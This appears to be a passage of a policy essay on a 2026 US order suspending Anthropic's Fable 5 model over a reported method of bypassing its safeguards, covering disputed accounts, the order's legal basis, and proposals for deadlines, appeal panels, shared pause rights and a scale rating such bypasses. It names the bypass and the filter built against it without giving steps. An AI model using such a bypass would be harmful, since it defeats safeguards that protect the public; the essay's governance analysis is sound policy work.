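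Amazon had no formal say in the release. But it was Anthropic's largest investor, its main cloud supplier and a competitor, as IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* points out. The Cairo Review therefore suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of advanced AI. Nothing public shows that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic, and the withdrawal threatened Amazon's own investment. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon would not confirm any talks with officials, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026).

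Anthropic and the government still disagree about what happened on 12 June.

| Question | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic get a chance to act first? | It had no warning before that day | Amodei "refused" to fix the fault or withdraw the model |
| How serious was the fault? | Minor, since other public models could find the same software flaws | Serious enough to restrict the model |
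| What was the evidence? | Officials described it only verbally | The government's own assessment of the risks |

The word "refused" comes from David Sacks, a White House adviser. According to the Cairo Review, many details remain classified or disputed, and intelligence agencies were probably involved, though this is unconfirmed.

### An order on uncertain authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of such a letter unprecedented.

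Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Lutnick's order was lawful. He cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Fable's customers receive answers to their questions, but not its weights or code, and the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because, under the department's own guidance, a merely potential transfer of technology does not count as an export.

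No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald, so the government could control the release in practice, whether or not it had the legal authority.

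It is also unclear which officials judged the model too dangerous. Amazon had sent a warning to the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and five weeks later, in July, he told a House committee that there had been no review by other departments and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied the order was "based on a phone call". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. Yet according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI might have viewed the safeguards differently on 12 June, or another agency might have made the decision.

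By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Officials can reasonably say that pressure got a fault fixed within three weeks. Anthropic can reply that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran those tests itself after the order, and an independent body should have run them beforehand.

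### A named authority with a deadline

Anthropic wants Congress to give the government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could name one agency to receive warnings, order tests and make the decision. With such a law, Jassy would have known whom to call and Kessler would have known who was responsible. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order's voluntary process. That may make companies more cooperative, but they cannot learn from it what would lead officials to use the tools.

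Specifying who was in charge would not have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because everyone already knew that they were. A government agency would also need support from elsewhere in government and enough experts to judge a company without depending on it.

Time limits would keep a review from dragging on only if the law also specified what happens when they expire. If silence counts as approval, an overworked agency may let a dangerous model through, but if it counts as refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing. The better choice probably depends on whether the model is already in use. A new model of the most dangerous kind could wait until the agency decides, with a judge able to order a decision if officials miss their deadline. An emergency suspension could take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless the agency produced written evidence. Under that rule, officials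 would have had to justify the Fable order by 19 June or let it end.

### Appeals and emergency pauses

A deadline does little to help a company that cannot challenge the evidence. The 2018 law behind the Fable order exempts export-control decisions from most of the court review that usually applies to government agencies, though companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Ordinary cases are also slow. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Department of War's blacklisting took more than five months to reach a first final ruling, long enough for competitors to release a better model.

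Congress could create a small appeal panel of judges and technical experts with security clearances and require it to rule within two weeks. The model should normally stay off until the panel rules, because making customers wait for a useful service is better than risking an attack on a power grid that nobody can undo. Finding experts would be difficult, since many of the best ones work for the laboratory under review or its competitors.

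A laboratory, its cloud host and the government could agree before a crisis on who may suspend what, for which customers, and who may restore it. Suppose the laboratory, a government agency and an independent testing body could each pause a model for two days, but two of the three had to agree to keep it off for longer. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that a safe model should be paused, the chance of an unnecessary pause would be 27%, and the chance of a longer one would be 2.8%. A cloud company that competes with the laboratory should have to report dangers but should not have a vote.

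The agreement should also allow partial shutdowns. When Fable's filters block a request, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In some emergencies, officials could ask for stricter filters instead of cutting off every customer. Regular drills would test whether the filters worked and whether the laboratory could identify the customers an order covered.

The parties would still need a way to judge how serious a fault was. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's own tests are right, the June fault would score low on the first measure. But Sacks thought the fault was serious, and the published proposal does not specify who would score it when a company and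 the government disagree. Since the companies writing the scale sell or host the models, an outside body should make the final assessment.

Shutdown rights have no effect on weights a developer has already published, and no agreement can force employees to stay. A board that expects a fight with its chief executive can still prepare by choosing a successor the staff respect, giving employees as full an explanation as the law allows, and making sure the company's main supplier cannot immediately hire everyone who leaves.
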